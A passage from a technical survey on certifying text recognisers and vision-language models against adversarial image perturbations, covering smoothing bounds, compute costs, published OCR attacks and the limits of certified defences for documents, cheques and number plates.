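Let q be the lower bound on the share of answers that the oracle puts in the winning group, and e its error rate. Seferis and colleagues correct the bound to

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

The correction is based on the assumption that there are only two groups and that the oracle is equally likely to err in either direction. Such errors pull every measured share towards one half, so if the measured share q is above one half, the correction raises it. In that case, q itself is a safe lower bound on the true share when the oracle's error rate e is unknown but below one half.

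Neither bound is safe if the errors are lopsided. Let a be the chance that the oracle accepts a harmful answer as harmless, and b the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b)

Using q as a lower bound is valid only if q ≥ a/(a + b). An oracle that makes only the first mistake has b = 0, so q is too high unless it equals 1. If we know only that neither error rate exceeds e, the safe bound is (q − e)/(1 − e).

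| q | e | Symmetric errors | Uncorrected q | Lopsided errors (a = e, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.90 | 0.895 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Using q without a correction matters little when the oracle is good. With the poor oracle in the second row, however, both published bounds would certify "harmless" even though the true majority could be harmful answers.

One can also avoid the correction by applying the theorem by Cohen and colleagues directly to the oracle's verdicts, since the model and the oracle together are a function from images to verdicts. The certificate then guarantees only that the oracle's majority verdict stays the same, whether or not that verdict is right.

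When answers are grouped by meaning, the groups can depend on the order of the samples, because the published algorithm compares each new answer with those it has already stored. For example, an oracle that accepts one wrong letter matches "cot" with both "cat" and "cog", but not "cat" with "cog". If "cot" comes first, all three form one group, but if "cat" comes first, "cog" starts its own.

A text recogniser is easier to smooth than a chatbot in this respect, because a computer can check whether two strings match exactly without an oracle. The comparison is free of error, so e is 0 and p equals q, and the order of the samples doesn't matter.

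Other certificates for vision-language models provide different guarantees. For example, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* certifies a predicted class against changes in properties such as shape, size and style.

### How large are current recognisers?

The recognisers certified with computed bounds have fewer than a million parameters, while some recognisers in use have at least a thousand times as many.

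| Model | Parameters | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| CTC and attention models in STR-Cert | 0.5 million each | exact string, computed bounds |
| ViTSTR in STR-Cert, five blocks | 0.7 million | exact string, computed bounds |
| CRNN | 8.3 million | none known |
| CLIP4STR-Huge | 1 billion | none known |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7 billion | harmful or harmless, sampling |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | harmful or harmless, sampling |

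The last two are general vision-language models, which can read text in images among other tasks. LLaVA is 10,000 times as large as the five-block ViTSTR. Size affects smoothing only by making each reading take longer, whereas computed bounds also become looser with every layer.

### What would a page cost?

The running times reported for other models allow a rough estimate for a page of 500 words, with each word certified separately. On a single graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to read 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values and so is close in size to a text strip. The larger ResNet-50 took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, also on one processor. Seferis and colleagues took 2.8 seconds for 100 samples and 38 seconds for 1,000, on four much more powerful processors. The table assumes that reading a word takes as long as these tasks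 and that time grows in proportion to the number of samples beyond the measured range.

| Method | 100 samples per word | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, CIFAR-10 network | 8 seconds | 75 seconds | 2.1 hours |
| Sampling, ResNet-50 | 55 seconds | 9 minutes | 15 hours |
| Sampling, LLaVA 1.6 | 23 minutes | 5.3 hours | 22 days |

For comparison, STR-Cert takes an average of 14 seconds per word with ViTSTR and 49 seconds with the CTC model, so the page would take about 1.9 hours and 6.8 hours respectively. With 1,000 samples, smoothing a small recogniser could therefore be much faster than computing bounds for it. Smoothing a vision-language model would be practical for an occasional important document but not for a large archive.

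Certifying every word on a page also requires a correction for multiple tests. With α = 0.001 for each word, a 500-word page could have 0.5 invalid certificates on average. To limit the risk of any invalid certificate on the page to 0.1%, each word needs α = 0.000002. With 1,000 unanimous samples per word, this lowers the largest possible radius from about 2.5σ to 2.2σ.

Storing intermediate results can save time when only the last part of a system changes. Nirala and colleagues smoothed CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They stored CLIP's internal representations of the noisy images, which made certification with new descriptions 46 times faster on ImageNet. A CTC system could store the logits for the noisy copies of an image and decode them again whenever the lexicon or language model changes.

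The estimates do not show how well recognisers read under this much noise. At σ = 0.25, the typical change to a pixel is 64 of 255 grey levels, and in the segmentation tests, training for such noise lowered accuracy by 7 points on one dataset and 27 on the other. A first experiment could train a standard recogniser on noisy strips and measure how often its readings agree. Taking 100 samples for each of the 200 images that Shao and colleagues used per dataset would require 20,000 readings per dataset, which would take a few seconds at the speed of the CIFAR-10 network.

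## Do the certificates cover the attacks made on text recognisers?

Certificates for text recognisers cover very few of the published attacks. Shao and colleagues certified nothing at a perturbation budget above 0.01. Many attacks change some pixels by at least ten times that much, and others alter the page before the system crops out the word.

### What the attacks change

The first attacks on text recognisers date from 2018, and most of them assume the attacker knows the network's weights. The attack in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* searches for a small change to an image that makes CRNN read a different common word of the same length. It succeeded on 99.96% to 100% of the images in three datasets. In one example, CRNN read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS", although a person could hardly tell the altered image from the original.

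Xu and colleagues attacked five recognisers in 2020, three with CTC decoders and two with attention decoders. They made the recognisers misread two characters as ones they had chosen in at least 99% of images, and caused some misreading in 92% to 100%. An attacker who didn't know the network did much worse. Images made to fool one recogniser fooled another 6% to 33% of the time, and fooled the commercial service Baidu OCR 21% to 27% of the time.

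An attacker can gain more from printed documents, because one misread word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract 4, a widely used open-source reader. They rendered 120 pairs of antonyms in 16 fonts. Depending on the font, Tesseract read 79% to 97% of the altered images as the opposite word. In an email about troops in Afghanistan, altering two words made Tesseract read an increase as a decrease. In another email, it read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19.

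On a white page, such changes look like grey dirt. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, therefore disguised them as a watermark. Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, made the attack faster and made the text recogniser Calamari-OCR output their chosen text in every case. Deleting a letter took the least change, because the recogniser tends to read a blurred letter as a blank. Much of this weakness does not depend on optimised perturbations, since even an ordinary, untuned watermark cut Calamari's accuracy from 100% to between 7% and 77%, depending on the font.

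The newest study, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, August 2026), attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a much larger kind of recogniser that uses a vision-language model to turn a whole page into text. The attack used only the text that DeepSeek-OCR returned and made at most 181 queries per page. It did not reach the success threshold on any of the nine pages in the pilot, and it never made the model output a text chosen in advance.

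That result is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. An attack counted as successful only if the new text had a similarity of at most 0.05 to the old one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Changing an invoice amount from 100 dollars to 900 would not have counted, though it would break any certificate for the exact string. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the model fell into a loop and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. A certified limit on output length would rule out that failure. Random sampling could in principle certify such a limit for a model of this size, by taking a vote across the samples on whether the output exceeds it.

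### One scale for attacks and certificates

The table shows the attacks on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, the largest certified budget is 0.01, or 0.005 if Shao and colleagues scaled pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Recogniser | Change per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* | CRNN | typically 0.010 to 0.024 | 99.96–100% |
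| Xu and colleagues | five recognisers | at most 0.1 | 92–100% |
| Chen and colleagues | Calamari-OCR | 0.32 for the watermark on white, plus up to 0.2 | 100% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-OCR | at most 0.031 | 0 of 9 pages |

The "typical" change in the first row is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels, assuming strips of 32 × 100 pixels. The range is wide partly because it is not entirely clear whether the paper reports the norm or its square. At least one pixel must change by the typical amount or more, so the average attack in this row lies outside the certified box or at its edge.

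The other rows give limits, and a successful attack may stay well below its limit. By the same conversion, Xu and colleagues' attacks that aimed for any misreading changed a typical pixel by only about 0.002 to 0.011, a range that overlaps with the certified budgets. These attacks may still fall outside the box, because an attack that keeps the L2 norm small tends to concentrate its changes on the edges of letters. A few pixels there may change by 0.05 while the rest hardly change.

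Chen and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that spreads the change evenly, as an L∞ attack does. To replace one letter on a clean white background, it changed a typical pixel by 0.033 to 0.051, at least three times the largest certified budget. The attack had to produce a particular letter, though, and an attacker who would accept any misreading might need a smaller change.

None of this contradicts a certificate or confirms one, because the attacks targeted other networks than the ones that Shao and colleagues certified.

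### Patches, marks and black-and-white scans

A sticker changes only a few pixels, but it changes them a lot. A black dot on a white sign changes the value of each pixel under it by nearly 1, so a certificate that covers changes of up to 0.01 per pixel does not cover the dot, however small it is.

Work on number plates has mostly moved towards physical attacks, because a driver can alter the plate but not the camera's image file. *Spot Evasion Attacks* (2019) studies spots placed on plates, and describes earlier work in which stickers made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) puts the pattern on a frame around the plate, because a sticker on the plate may be illegal in Texas. The pattern leaves the characters untouched but puts the image far outside the certified region.

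In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) added small accents and similar marks to the letters of a text before a computer rendered it as an image. People in a user study still understood the text, but production models from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google misread it. Each mark turns background into ink, so these images also lie outside the box.

For black-and-white scans, a certificate with a budget below 1 is true but useless. Balkanski et al. (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, point out that systems for reading cheques, invoices and number plates use such images. Each pixel can only stay as it is or flip, which is a change of 1, so the original is the only black-and-white image within the budget. To produce a useful certificate, the verifier would have to start from the grey scan and include the step that turns it black and white.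 With a budget of 0.01, only pixels within 0.01 of the threshold could then flip, but each flip would still be a change of 1.

Even very small geometric changes fall outside the box. Suppose ink and background differ by 0.6 and the text moves sideways by a fraction d of a pixel. With linear interpolation, a pixel at a sharp edge changes by 0.6d, so d can be at most 1/60 if the change is to stay within the box's limit of 0.01. Text could easily shift by more than that between two photographs taken from the same tripod.

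### Why a certified word is not a certified document

The same calculation shows why it is difficult to certify a whole document reader. Before the recogniser can read a word, a detector has to find it and cut it out of the page. Suppose a word is 200 pixels wide on the page and the system shrinks it to a strip 100 pixels wide. If a perturbation moves the detector's box by one pixel, the text in the strip moves by half a pixel. With the contrast above, edge pixels change by 0.3, which is 30 times the largest certified budget, even if no pixel on the page changed by more than 0.001.

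Text detectors are neural networks, so they too can be attacked. Wu, Dai and colleagues studied such attacks in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Deep Scene Text Detection*. A detector can also miss a word altogether, which leaves no strip to certify.

Song and Shmatikov describe how Tesseract analyses a page's layout, cuts the page into lines, and scales and normalises each line before recognising the text. Any of these steps can enlarge a perturbation. If a system stretches the contrast of faint text tenfold, a change of 0.001 on the page becomes 0.01 in the line image, and a certificate for changes of up to 0.005 no longer covers it.

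A verifier could handle the moving box by proving that the detector returns the same box for every page in the region, or by allowing several boxes and certifying the word for each. If the left, right, top and bottom edges can each take three positions, the second method has to cover 81 crops per word. On forms, the system can avoid the problem with less computation by reading each field at a fixed position, as long as it doesn't align the scan using pixels the attacker can change.

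Then there is the number of words. Take a page of 100 words, each of which gets a certificate with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that every word gets one is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. For a 99% chance of certifying the whole page, each word would need a probability of 0.9999. Real outcomes aren't independent, because a blurred page is hard throughout and a sharp one easy throughout, so more pages would pass than this suggests. But the average page would still have five words without a certificate, and 0.95 is generous. ViTSTR reached 0.969 on average at the smallest budget Shao and colleagues tested, and 0.554 at 0.005. At that second rate, even a line of ten words would have a chance of only 0.3%.

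These figures measure how rarely anyone could prove a page safe, not how many pages an attacker could alter, because an uncertified word may still be robust. An attacker can also look for the least robust word among those worth changing. Song and Shmatikov found words from their short list of opposites in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in the collection they used.

### Certified defences against patches and changes of style

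Certificates against patches exist for image classifiers. Salman and colleagues take a vote over masked copies of the image, each showing only a narrow band. This works because a small patch can affect only the copies that show part of it, and because one band of a dog is often enough to recognise the dog. The method works badly for a string of text. In a strip 100 pixels wide, each letter of "STOP" takes up about 25 pixels, so a 20-pixel band shows less than one letter.

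Patches large enough to cover a letter also limit what any method can certify. Suppose two pictures, one of "STOP" and one of "STEP", differ only in the third letter. An attacker who can cover that letter with a patch can make the pictures identical. No recogniser can then read both correctly, so no method can certify both readings. A certificate for text therefore has to be limited to patches that are too small to do this, or that lie beside the text, such as on the rim of a number plate.

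STR-Cert could in principle cover a small patch at a known position. If the position is unknown, the verifier needs one run for each possible position. A 10 × 10 pixel patch fits into a 20 × 100 pixel strip in 11 × 91 = 1,001 positions. At ViTSTR's average of 14 seconds per run, one word would take almost four hours. The bounds would probably be loose as well, since each pixel under the patch has a range of 1 instead of 0.002.

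*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* addresses changes of meaning or style. It uses text prompts to define a direction, such as a change of shape or size, and computes how far an image can move in that direction before the predicted class changes. The method relies on an exact formula for the boundary between classes, but a recogniser that writes out a string letter by letter has no such simple boundary. Like the method by Salman and colleagues, this one certifies a class rather than a string.

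Some defences for number plate recognisers rely on training alone. *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks* (2023) uses line patches to find the parts of a character where a mark is most likely to cause a misreading, then trains a second recogniser to withstand such marks. This can make attacks harder, but the evidence covers only the marks tested in the study.

### When is an exact certificate worth the cost?

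Certificates are probably best suited to cheques that customers photograph and upload. The customer controls every pixel of the file and may gain from one specific error, such as a 1 read as a 7. The bank has only a few fields to certify. If there are five, and each can be certified with probability 0.95, the bank would obtain all five certificates for 77% of cheques, again assuming independence, and a clerk could check the rest. An amount also needs only 12 labels (ten digits, a decimal point and an end marker), so each frame has 11 margins to prove instead of 41.

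A customer who controls the file could change the picture by more than 0.01, for example by painting in another digit, but that would leave evidence. A change within 0.01 would still look right to a clerk who examined the picture after a dispute, which is why the small limit matters. If nobody ever looks at the picture, a certificate for invisible changes protects very little, because the customer can make a visible change instead.

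Number plates are a weaker case for certification, even though one misread character can send a fine to the wrong person. The attacker controls the plate but not the image file, and distance, light and angle change from one photograph to the next. An attack that survives these changes has to be coarse, which puts it outside the certified box. A police force would learn more from testing printed frames and stickers, and could reduce the harm by checking whether the plate it has read is registered to a car of the same make and colour as the one photographed.

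For most other uses, such as searching an archive or translating a menu, empirical testing seems enough. Hardly anyone gains from a particular misreading, and blur, stains and odd typefaces cause far more errors than attackers do. The results for Baidu OCR suggest that attacks are also harder when outsiders can't see the weights, although hiding them doesn't guarantee safety and someone may find a better attack. Printing makes attacks harder still. Song and Shmatikov found that changes strong enough to survive printing were usually so large that Tesseract rejected the image as noise, though one altered word did fool it after printing and scanning.

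Certification with computed bounds also means accepting lower ordinary accuracy, because it works only for recognisers much smaller than the most accurate ones. An archive that replaced a large recogniser with one it could certify would probably misread many more words every day, to prevent attacks that might never happen.
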